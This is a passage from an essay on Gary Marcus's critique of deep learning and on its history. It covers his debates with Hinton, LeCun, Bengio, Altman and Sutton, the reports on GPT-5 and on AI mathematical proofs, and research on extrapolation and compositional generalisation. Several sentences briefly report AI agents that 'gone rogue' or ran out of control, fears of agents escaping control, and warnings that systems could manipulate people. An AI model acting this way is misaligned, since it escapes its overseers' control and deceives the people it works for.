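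The technical argument against deep learning is part of this programme. The first guardrail on his list was research funding for AI that could reason about human values, which he called "a long way away". He thought generative AI was not a good basis for it, and was asking the government to pay for the alternative he had been recommending to companies for years. The safety reviews and audits don't depend on that argument, so a senator who expected scaling to succeed could have supported them just as easily, and perhaps with more urgency.

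In his testimony Altman, like Marcus, asked for a new agency with the power to grant and withdraw licences, and Gizmodo reported this under the headline *An AI Skeptic Agreed With Altman*. Their reasons, which Hendrix also records, were nearly opposite. Altman said licensing was needed less for what the models could already do than for what they might do on the way to AGI. Marcus wanted review immediately, because companies were giving unreliable systems to enormous numbers of people. Montgomery opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses. Congress did not create the agency. Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing* (2023) presented Marcus as an expert warning that the nation's fate might depend on tough rules. The hearing made him better known as an advocate of regulation than as a critic of scaling, and the two reputations later diverged.

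### Reports of diminishing returns

In March 2024 Marcus predicted that by the end of the year there would be seven to ten models at about GPT-4's level, no massive advance beyond it, and no robust solution to hallucination. In November several news reports seemed to support him. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known believers in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off.

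Marcus said in his newsletter that the reports confirmed his view. He told Hoffmann that people had dismissed him in 2022 by pointing to the scaling laws and promising to get more data, but that companies doing big training runs were now "not getting the results they expected". He was sure the mood in the industry would change, though he didn't know when, and he thought the market might crash before the interview went to print. Altman responded to the wider discussion by posting "there is no wall".

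The reports were the best evidence the critics had received since 2022, because much of the information came from people inside the companies. But the reports were about pre-training. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, released in September, improved through reinforcement learning and more computation when answering. Even if pre-training was yielding less, companies could still make rapid progress by adding other methods, and over the next two years the leading ones did.

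### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Altman warned that it was not a reasoning model and would not "crush benchmarks". On OpenAI's own test of short factual questions, it hallucinated 37% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4o, the company's standard model. But it cost developers thirty times as much as GPT-4o per input token, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service in July. Marcus called it a "nothing burger", which was unfair given the drop in hallucinations. GPT-4.5 is still the closest thing to a public test of how much more pre-training alone improves a model, and the test went fairly well for the critics, because the model was better than its predecessor but not by enough for OpenAI to keep selling it at that price.

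GPT-5 followed on 7 August 2025. Expectations were much higher, partly because Altman had raised them. He compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject. The launch presentation contained charts whose bars did not match their numbers. On the first day, a fault in the software that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model made GPT-5 seem less intelligent than it was. Users protested so loudly at losing GPT-4o that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. Within days, Marcus published a post calling GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming".

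After GPT-5, much of the press agreed with Marcus. The computer scientist Cal Newport, writing in The New Yorker, asked what would happen if AI did not get much better than this, and revisited Marcus's 2022 essay and the ridicule it had met. The Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". A June paper by Apple researchers, on puzzles that reasoning models failed to solve, had already made journalists more receptive. In early September The New York Times published Marcus's guest essay "How to Rethink A.I." He called GPT-5 a step forward but nothing like the revolution people had expected, and wrote that the chances of AGI by 2027 now seemed remote. He recommended three ideas from cognitive science: internal models of the world, some built-in core knowledge, and hybrids of neural networks and symbols. Almost no critic of deep learning had reached such a large and sympathetic audience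 before.

GPT-5 was weaker evidence for a wall than the coverage suggested. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computation to train it than to train GPT-4.5, so its reception doesn't show much about what happens when a company scales up. The evaluation group METR estimated that GPT-5 would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people about 2 hours 17 minutes. The figure for OpenAI's o3 four months earlier was roughly an hour and a half, so the gain was in line with the recent trend. Three weeks before the launch, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Marcus was right that GPT-5 fell short of what Altman had promised, but many readers wrongly concluded from this that progress had stalled.

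### Television and theorems in 2026

Mathematical results changed the mood. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* traces them from May 2026, when AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow in September and hundreds more results in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, made with the company's model Claude.

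In his television appearances during these months, Marcus talked mainly about regulation. On 29 September President Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies. PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026) reported that many of them had called for a slowdown after several incidents in which AI agents "gone rogue". That evening Marcus gave an interview that the broadcaster headlined *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). He wanted independent evaluators, much as he had in 2023.

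Marcus did not endorse every warning about AI. PBS News Hour Classroom's *Should AI companies be allowed to 'self-regulate'?* (2026), a school lesson based on the interview, asks pupils to explain how some warnings are misguided "according to Gary Marcus" and why they think the programme chose him as its expert. His message was starker on Fox Business on 5 October. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reported his warnings that AI would cost human lives and that the White House's reliance on self-policing left infrastructure vulnerable.

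Marcus had called the technology both unreliable and dangerous since 2023, and the two claims are consistent. A system that is wrong one time in a hundred can do more damage than one that is wrong half the time, because people trust it with more. Still, some of the fears behind the September meeting were about agents escaping control, and those fears are more plausible if the agents are capable.

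Two days after the Riemann announcement, Marcus wrote more plainly about AI's capabilities in his newsletter. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. As far as he could tell, AI could not have done it alone, since Alpöge had guided the work for months and the work relied on proof-checking software that few other fields can match. If AGI had arrived, he wrote, nobody would have needed the mathematician. He compared the result to Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, an astonishing feat that changed little outside chess. He thought current AI was still not trustworthy enough for many uses or profitable enough to justify the money spent on it.

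One weakness of the chess comparison is that Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers questions about the law. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström drew nearly the opposite lesson. He thinks skill in mathematics has much in common with skill in AI research, and he sees the proof as a warning of machines that could soon improve themselves.

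Häggström also recalled that in September 2024 Marcus had rebuked an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. In his November post, Marcus mentions a different prediction from 2024, that methods relying on formal checking would help mathematics more than other fields, but not the rebuke. Others were surprised too. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that someone would settle the hypothesis in 2035, and a month earlier Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested 2050.

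Other writers mostly treated the proof as a turning point. Romero (2026) defended the title of *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* as a plain description. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the British mathematician Kit Yates (2026) expected people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quoted the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on why this result differed from earlier ones: until then, a sceptic could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI.

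The remaining doubts were about human understanding. De Toffoli and Duede accept that AI is settling important conjectures, but they argue that a proof must give people insight and be something they can share and understand. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

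## Why did the dispute with deep learning's leaders become personal, and where have they converged?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. They had kept working on neural networks when much of the field had abandoned the approach, and Marcus has spent most of his career criticising that work. Both sides remember being dismissed. Their exchanges have often been rude, but most were also about what engineers should build into a machine before it starts to learn.

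### Hinton and the aether

Hinton once tried to reconcile neural networks with symbols. In 1990 he edited a special issue of the journal Artificial Intelligence on "connectionist symbol processing", which included a paper by David Touretzky on a neural network that built and manipulated composite symbols. Marcus thinks this was the right approach and says he has never found out why Hinton gave it up. In Nautilus he passed on guesses that Hinton resented the field's dismissal of him, particularly in the early 2000s, or that deep learning's success won him over.

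By 2015 Hinton was openly hostile to symbols. In "Aetherial Symbols", a talk at a Stanford workshop, he compared them to the aether, the invisible substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought must fill space because light waves seemed to need something to travel through. Physicists later abandoned the idea. The comparison implies that researchers believe in symbols inside the mind only because reasoning seems to need them.

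Marcus, who was also speaking at the workshop, asked Hinton during the coffee break to clarify Hinton's closing proposal. It looked to Marcus like a neural version of a stack, a standard data structure that lets a program set aside unfinished tasks and return to the most recent one first. By Marcus's account, Hinton refused to answer and told him to go away.

If a network can learn to work like a stack, Marcus can say it manipulates symbols, and Hinton can say nobody needed to program it. The Noema exchange reached the same point seven years later.

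Also in 2015, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote in Nature that operations on large vectors (lists of numbers) should replace manipulating symbols by rules. Hinton later told European Union leaders that putting more money into symbolic methods would be "a huge mistake", like investing in internal combustion engines in the era of electric cars. The remark hurt Marcus's feelings, and it was also advice about other people's research budgets.

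### How much should engineers build in?

LeCun was more willing to argue in public. He and Marcus debated at New York University on 5 October 2017. *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, the announcement from NYU's Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, presented the event as AI's version of the nature–nurture debate. LeCun held that general mechanisms for learning from the environment would matter most, while Marcus held that systems would stay limited without much more innate machinery for particular domains, such as an expectation that objects continue to exist when out of sight.

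Three months later, Marcus's ten-point critique of deep learning started another argument. Synced (2018) reported that the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich answered Marcus's call for more structure by listing structure that networks already had, including convolution and memory units. LeCun agreed with Dietterich and suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning (training on labelled examples). He also said that Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations.

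LeCun and Marcus were close on innate structure, as convolution, the basis of LeCun's best-known work, shows. A convolutional network slides the same small filter across the whole image, so a filter trained to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. Engineers have built in the assumption that position doesn't matter. LeCun therefore accepted innate structure, but only a minimal kind that leaves the network to learn the content of the images. Marcus wanted built-in structure for content, such as objects, people and causes. In a discussion with the linguist Christopher Manning, which the Stanford AI Lab (2018) hosted that February, LeCun called structure a necessary evil, and Manning called it a necessary good.

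In November 2018, LeCun said much the same thing on Twitter that Marcus had been saying. In posts that The Next Web reproduced, he wrote that researchers had deep learning but not AGI, so they were obviously missing something, and that the interesting question was what. He insisted only that deep learning would be "part of the solution".

Even so, they argued for another year, and Marcus caused some of the bad feeling. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, dates his offensive to December 2018, when he accused deep learning's supporters of an "imperialist" attitude and pressed LeCun on whether he saw any place for old-fashioned AI.

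### Bengio and the meaning of "deep learning"

The debate with Bengio in Montreal on 23 December 2019 was much friendlier, partly because Bengio had himself identified several things that networks lacked. Earlier that month he had called for "System 2" deep learning, using psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. JPT, a petroleum engineers' magazine, summarised his aim as networks that could handle compositionality (understanding a whole from its parts and their arrangement), situations unlike the training data, and causes. Marcus had complained of similar gaps in 2018.

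But Bengio wanted to fill the gaps with new kinds of network. His suggested reading on the debate's official page, *The Best Way Forward For AI*, included work on one design made of nearly independent modules and another that attends to only a few things at a time. Marcus's list included his own 1999 experiment on babies. After two minutes of listening to syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga", seven-month-olds noticed when entirely new syllables broke the pattern. Marcus took this as evidence that people handle abstract rules very early in life, though babies have already learned a lot by seven months.

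AIhub (2020) reported that Bengio and Marcus found common ground on hybrid systems and differed over terminology and history. *Thoughts on AI Debate 2*, a blog post by the software developer gigasquid (2020), described a larger difference. Bengio argued that deep learning could reach general AI "through its own paradigm", while Marcus argued that it could not do so alone.

Whether those two descriptions conflict depends on what counts as deep learning, which Marcus and Bengio argued about in writing over the Christmas holidays. Marcus called his first instalment "The Deep Learning Pivot". He later told MIT Technology Review that Bengio had described deep learning in the debate as committed only to being neurologically based. LeCun had defined it a year earlier as "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions". Under definitions this broad, deep learning can hardly hit a wall, because any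 trainable system that gets past the wall counts as deep learning. Marcus's definition of a hybrid is also too broad, because a system that gets past the wall can be counted as a hybrid rather than as evidence against him.

### Altman and the "mediocre deep learning skeptic"

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, an image generator, in April 2022, a month after the Nautilus essay. Sam Altman celebrated with a post wishing for the confidence of a "mediocre deep learning skeptic". He didn't name Marcus, but the pictures in his post resembled the essay's artwork. According to Marcus, OpenAI's Greg Brockman then posted DALL-E 2's illustration of the essay's title, with the words garbled, and LeCun joined the mockery in May.

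Marcus replied on 9 April that the essay had "actually" been about compositionality. The Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Gary Marcus* preserves that post and another complaining that image generators could not reliably represent even a red cube and a blue cube. The weakness was real, and Brockman's misspelt picture was arguably another case of it. But the reply summarises the essay poorly, because only one sentence of it deals with parts and wholes. Altman had presented a new system that did something earlier ones could not, but he had made no argument.

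In November 2023 Altman told an audience in Cambridge that scaling up language models would not be enough to reach AGI, which would need another breakthrough. Marcus announced that Altman had "gone full Marcus". But Altman disagreed with Marcus about how close scaling was to its limit. He had also said that language models could still improve a great deal and that the peak was "still pretty far away", and the next three years of progress mostly support him on this point.

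The quarrel resumed in June 2025, after Altman published an essay saying humanity was close to building superintelligence. Wilkins reported in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic* that Marcus had compared Altman to Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos collapsed after investigators found that it had deceived investors. Altman answered that he couldn't tell whether Marcus was "a troll or just extremely intellectually dishonest". He pointed to hundreds of millions of happy users and added, "we deliver, he keeps ordering us off his lawn". Marcus said he would be praising OpenAI if it weren't for the hype.

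Altman's user numbers show that people find ChatGPT useful, which Marcus had not denied, but they have no bearing on whether superintelligence is near. The comparison with Holmes was unfair, though, because her product did not work and Altman's did. Marcus and Altman have argued mostly through posts like these. Marcus says Altman politely declined when someone proposed a debate at Davos.

### Who builds, and who gets the money

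Altman's "we deliver" implies a more serious charge, that critics find fault with other people's systems without building better ones. Marcus has run AI companies. He sold his start-up Geometric Intelligence to Uber and launched Uber's AI lab (Joyner, 2017, *NYU's Gary Marcus is an Artificial Intelligence Contrarian*), and he later co-founded a robotics company, Robust.AI. But neither Geometric Intelligence nor Robust.AI produced a general system that rivals the big language models.

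The record of purely symbolic systems doesn't help his case either. Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense as logical rules, now holds more than 25 million statements but has not produced anything like general intelligence. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a reprint of a Nature article from November 2025, the MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling says that turning common sense into mathematics is "almost surely a bad idea".

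The critics reply that nobody has funded a fair test of the alternatives to deep learning. Marcus wrote in Nautilus that almost all research investment had moved to deep learning, and he quoted the linguist Emily Bender's complaint that overpromising about models like GPT-3 had sucked "the oxygen out of the room" for other research. He later argued that a small fraction of the spending on language models would be enough to show whether the alternatives work.

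This reply is only partly convincing. No company has spent as much on general-purpose hybrids as the leading ones have spent on scaling, so the absence of such hybrids proves little. But deep learning broke through in 2012 without a large budget, when Hinton and two students used two gaming graphics cards to train the network that transformed image recognition. If symbols offered an equally large advantage, a small team should be able to demonstrate it on an important problem.

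Small teams have produced more modest demonstrations. Jiayuan Mao, a former student of Kaelbling's, used a neural network to recognise objects and a symbolic program to answer questions about how they were related, such as whether the rubber object was behind the green one. She told Nature that a purely neural system would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, whereas hers needed a tenth as many and reached 92% with a hundredth as many. But the scenes contain simple objects such as balls and cubes, for which it is easy to write rules.

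A criticism can be correct even if the critic has nothing better to offer, so the charge that critics don't build is more reason to doubt Marcus's proposed alternative than his criticism of deep learning.

### LeCun turns to world models

LeCun now criticises language models at least as harshly as Marcus does. In *Things are so desperate at OpenAI* (August 2025), Marcus wrote that LeCun had told him in 2022 that deep learning was categorically not hitting a wall, then started dismissing language models that December. Marcus suspected that LeCun changed his position because ChatGPT had just eclipsed Galactica, the model from LeCun's own company.

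The dates don't fit this theory well. LeCun published a long proposal for a different kind of AI in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. That autumn, still before its release, Marcus told ZDNET that LeCun was coming around to his views. LeCun became blunter after ChatGPT, but he had already reached his main conclusion.

He also had a consistent reason for rejecting Marcus's slogan, which was that language models are only one form of deep learning. Marcus concedes this but answers that no other form had solved reasoning or hallucination either.

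LeCun's alternative is a world model, a system that learns to predict what will happen next and what its own actions would change. Predicting every pixel of a video is hopeless because nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move, so in LeCun's design a neural network learns an abstract summary of the scene and predicts how that summary will change. Engineers don't write any symbols or rules for it, and they train it by gradually adjusting its weights, as they do with other deep networks.

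LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to build such systems at a new company, AMI Labs. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported his reasons for the move and his view that language models are a dead end. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, noted that he was raising $1 billion for his own venture while warning of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raised their prices. He therefore has a financial interest in the argument, though he held his view before he founded the company. His venture also means that at least one alternative to language models has substantial funding, which the critics had long asked for.

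In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand the physical world. According to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, he granted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, because these tasks involve predictable sequences. He argued that most of what happens in the real world is much harder to predict. Any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

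The teenager has also spent about sixteen years watching how things move, which helps LeCun's case, since he thinks machines need that kind of background too. His account of mathematics is weaker. Nobody could have predicted the steps of proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades, and training with rewards for answers that a computer can check probably explains the models' success better.

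The three Turing laureates are no longer on the same side of the dispute. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he had recently changed his mind about how well these systems reason (Fortune, 2023), and he warned that they could learn to manipulate people. Bengio shares his alarm and has proposed "scientist AI", which Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* describes as aiming for honest, reliable predictions. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called recent incidents of AI agents running out of control "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed containment. Marcus agrees with LeCun about the limits of language models, but his calls for regulation put him closer to Hinton and Bengio.

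### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton's criticism was more surprising, because supporters of scaling had for years cited his essay *The Bitter Lesson* to argue for ever larger language models. He made it in *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 podcast interview with him.

Sutton argued that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, but an intelligent system must learn what will happen. An animal predicts, acts, sees the result and adjusts. A chatbot's weights don't change when a user replies unexpectedly, and it has no goal in the world that would make one answer right and another wrong. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson because language models rely on human knowledge in the form of writing.

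Patel asked why companies couldn't start with a language model and then train it by trial and error, as they had done with the models that reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton said that mathematics was different because its consequences can be computed, while facts about the physical world have to be learned. He conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but said it had always turned out badly in practice. He suggested that this was because researchers get locked into it, but admitted he was speculating.

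Patel also raised the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on culture. No one person could work out every step of hunting and preparing a seal in the Arctic, so the young have to imitate their elders. Sutton accepted this but considered imitation a small addition to trial-and-error learning. He thought that researchers who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

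The mathematical results of 2026 support Patel's proposal, since models that started from human text went well beyond the Olympiad with further training. The results don't refute Sutton, who had treated mathematics as a separate case, and they have little bearing on his complaint that models don't keep learning on the job.

### Who was first, and what still divides them

Marcus began his response minutes after reading a tweet summarising the interview. In *Game over for pure LLMs*, he wrote that "you could literally search and replace Sutton's name with mine". He added that almost every major thinker in AI had come around to a critique he had been presenting since 2019, naming LeCun, Sutton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In slides for a 2023 talk at the International Monetary Fund, he traced his scepticism to his 2012 remark about deep learning that "a better ladder doesn't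 necessarily get you to the moon".

Sutton replied graciously, crediting Marcus with being the first to take up the fight over the limits of language models and with arguing the case well. Marcus can fairly claim to have been an early and persistent critic. The case that he converted anyone is weaker, because Sutton had worked on learning from experience for decades and LeCun developed his world models from his own research.

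Sutton and Marcus both think that language models lack a proper model of the world and that standard training does nothing to make a network generalise well. But Sutton objects that these models rely too much on human knowledge, while Marcus wants engineers to build more of it in. In the same interview, Sutton said that general methods such as search and learning had "totally won" against symbolic ones. Marcus acknowledged in his post that he would put more weight on neurosymbolic methods and innate constraints, and Sutton more on reinforcement learning, and that either of them might be right.

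Neither LeCun nor Sutton has since moved towards hybrids. Two months after the interview, Sutton told Nature that adding a manually crafted symbolic element was "probably a mistake". The same article, which Scientific American reprinted, cited LeCun's view that neurosymbolic approaches are "incompatible" with how neural networks learn. Marcus has more support elsewhere in the field. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its members in 2025, before AI began settling famous conjectures. The vast majority said that neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence, and most thought that reaching it would take a lot of symbolic AI.

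## Can neural networks go beyond their training examples and model causes?

Marcus's argument about extrapolation began with a small experiment in 1998. He trained a neural network to copy binary numbers, so the correct output was always the same as the input. All the training numbers were even, which in binary means they ended in 0. He then tested the network on odd numbers, which end in 1. He reported that people given the same examples usually copy the odd numbers without trouble, but the network failed.

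### Why the network fails on odd numbers

The simplest version has four input units, four output units and a weight from every input to every output. Each output y_j is the sum of the inputs x_i multiplied by their weights w_ij. After each example, the training rule changes every weight by

Δw_ij = η (t_j − y_j) x_i

where t_j is the correct output and η is a small constant. Because the change is a product, a weight can't move when its input is 0. The fourth input is 0 in every even number, so training never touches the weights that lead from it. The fourth output, meanwhile, has only ever had 0 as its correct answer.

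Suppose all the weights start at 0. After enough training on 0010, 0100, 0110 and the other even numbers, the weight from each of the first three inputs to the matching output rises to 1, and the others end up at 0. The network now copies every even number. But if the input is 0111 (seven), the output is 0110 (six). More even numbers won't help, and neither will an extra layer of units, because the weights from the fourth input still never change.

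In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Mitchell and Bowers (2021) ran a five-digit version 100 times. The network copied all the even numbers and, on average, 12% of the odd ones. The correct odd numbers were probably luck, since the unused weights kept their random starting values.

In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) found four simple changes that bring the error on odd numbers close to zero. One swaps the code, so that a 0 switches a unit on and a 1 leaves it off, which they called "a cheap hack". Another forces the weights to preserve everything in the input. A third turns the binary digits into a single ordinary number and learns to multiply it by one. This works for numbers of any size, but it avoids the original difficulty.

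The fourth change is convolution, as in LeCun's image networks. Every position shares the same weights, so what the network learns about copying the first three digits automatically applies to the fourth. In Mitchell and Bowers's test, a convolutional network copied 100% of the odd numbers. Convolution is almost two decades older than Marcus's challenge, but according to Mitchell and Bowers, he still considered the problem unsolved in 2020.

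The experiment therefore shows a limit of networks that learn each weight separately, not of neural networks in general. Marcus can point out that engineers had built a helpful assumption about the task into every successful design.

The test is also less fair than it looks. The even numbers fit the rule "copy everything" and the rule "copy the first three digits, then write 0" equally well. People choose the first because they assume every position works the same way. Mitchell and Bowers suggest replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols, different at each position and shuffled in the output. People would then find it much harder to guess what to do with a symbol they had never seen.

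A related failure occurs even when numbers are not encoded in binary. The 2018 paper *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* describes networks that learned to copy single numbers between −5 and 5. When the networks were tested on numbers between −20 and 20, their errors grew steeply as soon as the numbers left the training range.

### Babies, "jump" and "dax"

Marcus's best-known evidence that people do better is his 1999 infant study. In the first experiment, 16 babies heard sequences with either an ABA pattern ("ga ti ga") or an ABB pattern ("ga ti ti"). They then heard sequences of new words, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and each sequence played for as long as the baby looked towards the loudspeaker. The babies looked for about nine seconds when the pattern was unfamiliar and about six when it was familiar. A simple neural network with the same training did not tell the patterns apart,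 again because it had never adjusted the weights for the new words.

Seven months of hearing speech may have helped the babies, though Marcus later cited work suggesting that even newborns can do something similar. Mitchell and Bowers showed that a network that shares its weights, this time across words, can do this task too. Their result doesn't establish how babies do it.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, asked a similar question about the kind of network that then dominated machine translation. Anyone who learns that "dax" is a verb can immediately understand "dax twice", and they wanted to know whether a network could do the same. Their dataset, SCAN, has 20,910 commands built from 13 English words, and each command has one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP. They tried 180 network designs, and the table gives the best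 result on each test.

| What the test required | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| New commands chosen at random | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combining "turn left" with other words, after training on it alone | 90.3% |
| Combining "jump" with other words, after training on it alone | 1.2% |

The first result is impressive, and one network still reached about 93% accuracy after training on only 4% of the commands. The gap between "turn left" and "jump" probably comes from how each action appeared in training. Turning left also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the training data included it in longer sequences, while jumping appeared only by itself. After training on 32 different combinations with "jump", the network got 88.4% of the others right.

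One network even failed on "jump right and turn left", although it correctly followed the longer "jump right and turn left twice". Marcus took the results as support for his 2001 prediction. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. Convolutional networks later did better on it, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), their errors still weren't systematic.

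Six years after the first paper, the same two researchers largely solved the "jump" problem without adding any symbolic components. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used a small transformer with about 1.4 million parameters and changed only its training. It was trained on 100,000 small puzzles, each with its own randomly generated rules, instead of on one fixed language. Each puzzle gave a few worked examples followed by new questions, so the model had to learn how to pick up new words and combine them.

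Lake and Baroni compared the network with 25 people on a made-up language in which, for example, "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant "repeat three times". People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. They had trained the network on human-like mistakes as well as right answers, so the close match is partly by design. On SCAN's "jump" test, the network's error rate was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of network with ordinary training.

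This refutes the strong claim that a standard neural network can't combine words systematically. But the network still got all of SCAN's longer sequences wrong. Lake and Baroni concluded that it could handle a new word in a familiar kind of puzzle, but not an unfamiliar kind. Critics could fairly say that people don't need to train on 100,000 artificial languages to learn this, though children do get years of practice with a real one.

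### What counts as outside the training data?

These arguments assume a shared understanding of "outside the training examples". LeCun and two colleagues at Facebook argued that the usual mathematical definition makes the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation useless. That definition treats the training examples as points in space. Their convex hull is a skin stretched tightly around them, plus everything inside it. A new point inside the hull is interpolation, and one outside it is extrapolation.

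With two or three measurements per example, a large dataset fills its hull well. With many measurements, it doesn't. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball of d dimensions. When d is large, a new point will probably fall inside the hull only if the number of examples exceeds roughly

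2^(d/2) / d

For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion examples. A colour image of just 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, for which the formula gives a number with more than 450 digits.

Because real images aren't scattered evenly, they also checked real datasets. They described each ImageNet photo by a trained network's internal features instead of by its pixels. With 10 of the 512 features, 90% of the test photos fell inside the hull of the training photos, but with 30, only 1% did. They concluded that successful networks are extrapolating nearly all the time, since image networks work well anyway.

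Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the earlier work had measured in the wrong space. A point on a curved road can lie between two towns without being on the straight line that joins them. He compressed the activity of the 128 units in a network's last hidden layer into between 2 and 16 numbers. Four or eight were enough to preserve the network's accuracy, and in that compressed space the vast majority of test images fell inside the hull of the training examples. Closeness to training examples also predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. He tested only small networks on two simple image datasets, but his result supports the critics' view that networks do best near their training examples.

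In 2018 Thomas Dietterich made the more radical objection, quoted by Mitchell and colleagues, that no method extrapolates. He said that what looks like extrapolation is interpolation in a representation that makes the old and new cases look the same. Mitchell and colleagues answered with Halley's comet. In 1705 Edmond Halley used Newton's law of gravity to predict the comet's return, though its orbit took twice as long as any Newton had known. Dietterich could say that Newton's law was the representation that made the comet resemble a planet. If so, finding such a representation is still the hard part, even if the prediction is called interpolation.

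The critics can make their point without the convex hull. A new cat photo and an odd number both lie outside it, but the cat photos in the training set already vary in most of the ways that the new one does, while the even numbers, written in binary, all end in 0. The critics can instead claim that networks are unreliable when a new case varies in a way that no training example did, or needs more steps than any of them. Multiplication is a convenient test of this claim because the answers are easy to check.

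### Multiplication

In October 2023 someone on X told Marcus that transformers can multiply and sent him a paper, "GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator". Marcus (2023), in *“Math is hard” — if you are an LLM*, thought the experiment was excellent but drew the opposite conclusion. The paper's model, MathGLM, had 2 billion parameters and was trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT, but its accuracy fell steadily as the numbers grew longer. A pocket calculator, which follows a multiplication algorithm, gets them all right without any training. Marcus concluded that the model relied on similarity to past examples and that a language model "*never* induces such an algorithm".

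He was right about MathGLM, but "never" was too strong. In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber reported in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* that a small version of GPT-2, a design from 2019, could multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. They first trained it to write out every step and then gradually removed the steps, so it learned to do them internally. With ordinary training, the same model could not multiply numbers with more than four digits. The network was capable of a solution that ordinary training had failed to find.

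Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, also raised the limit. When OpenAI's o1 appeared in September 2024, Deng found that it was fairly accurate at multiplying two numbers of up to about nine digits each, while GPT-4o did poorly beyond four digits each. Accuracy still fell as the numbers got longer, as Marcus would expect.

*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain both the improvement and the remaining weakness. It reports more than 200,000 training runs on simpler tasks, such as adding a list of numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by five. Transformers trained only on the final answers failed on all but the smallest problems. Training them to write out each running total after reading the list made the task far easier. But they learned a separate solution for each length of list,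 so training on lists of ten numbers helped little with lists of twenty, and sometimes made the results worse. Recurrent networks, which update a single memory at each step, reused the same solution across lengths. The weakness is therefore specific to transformers, the design that nearly all language models use.

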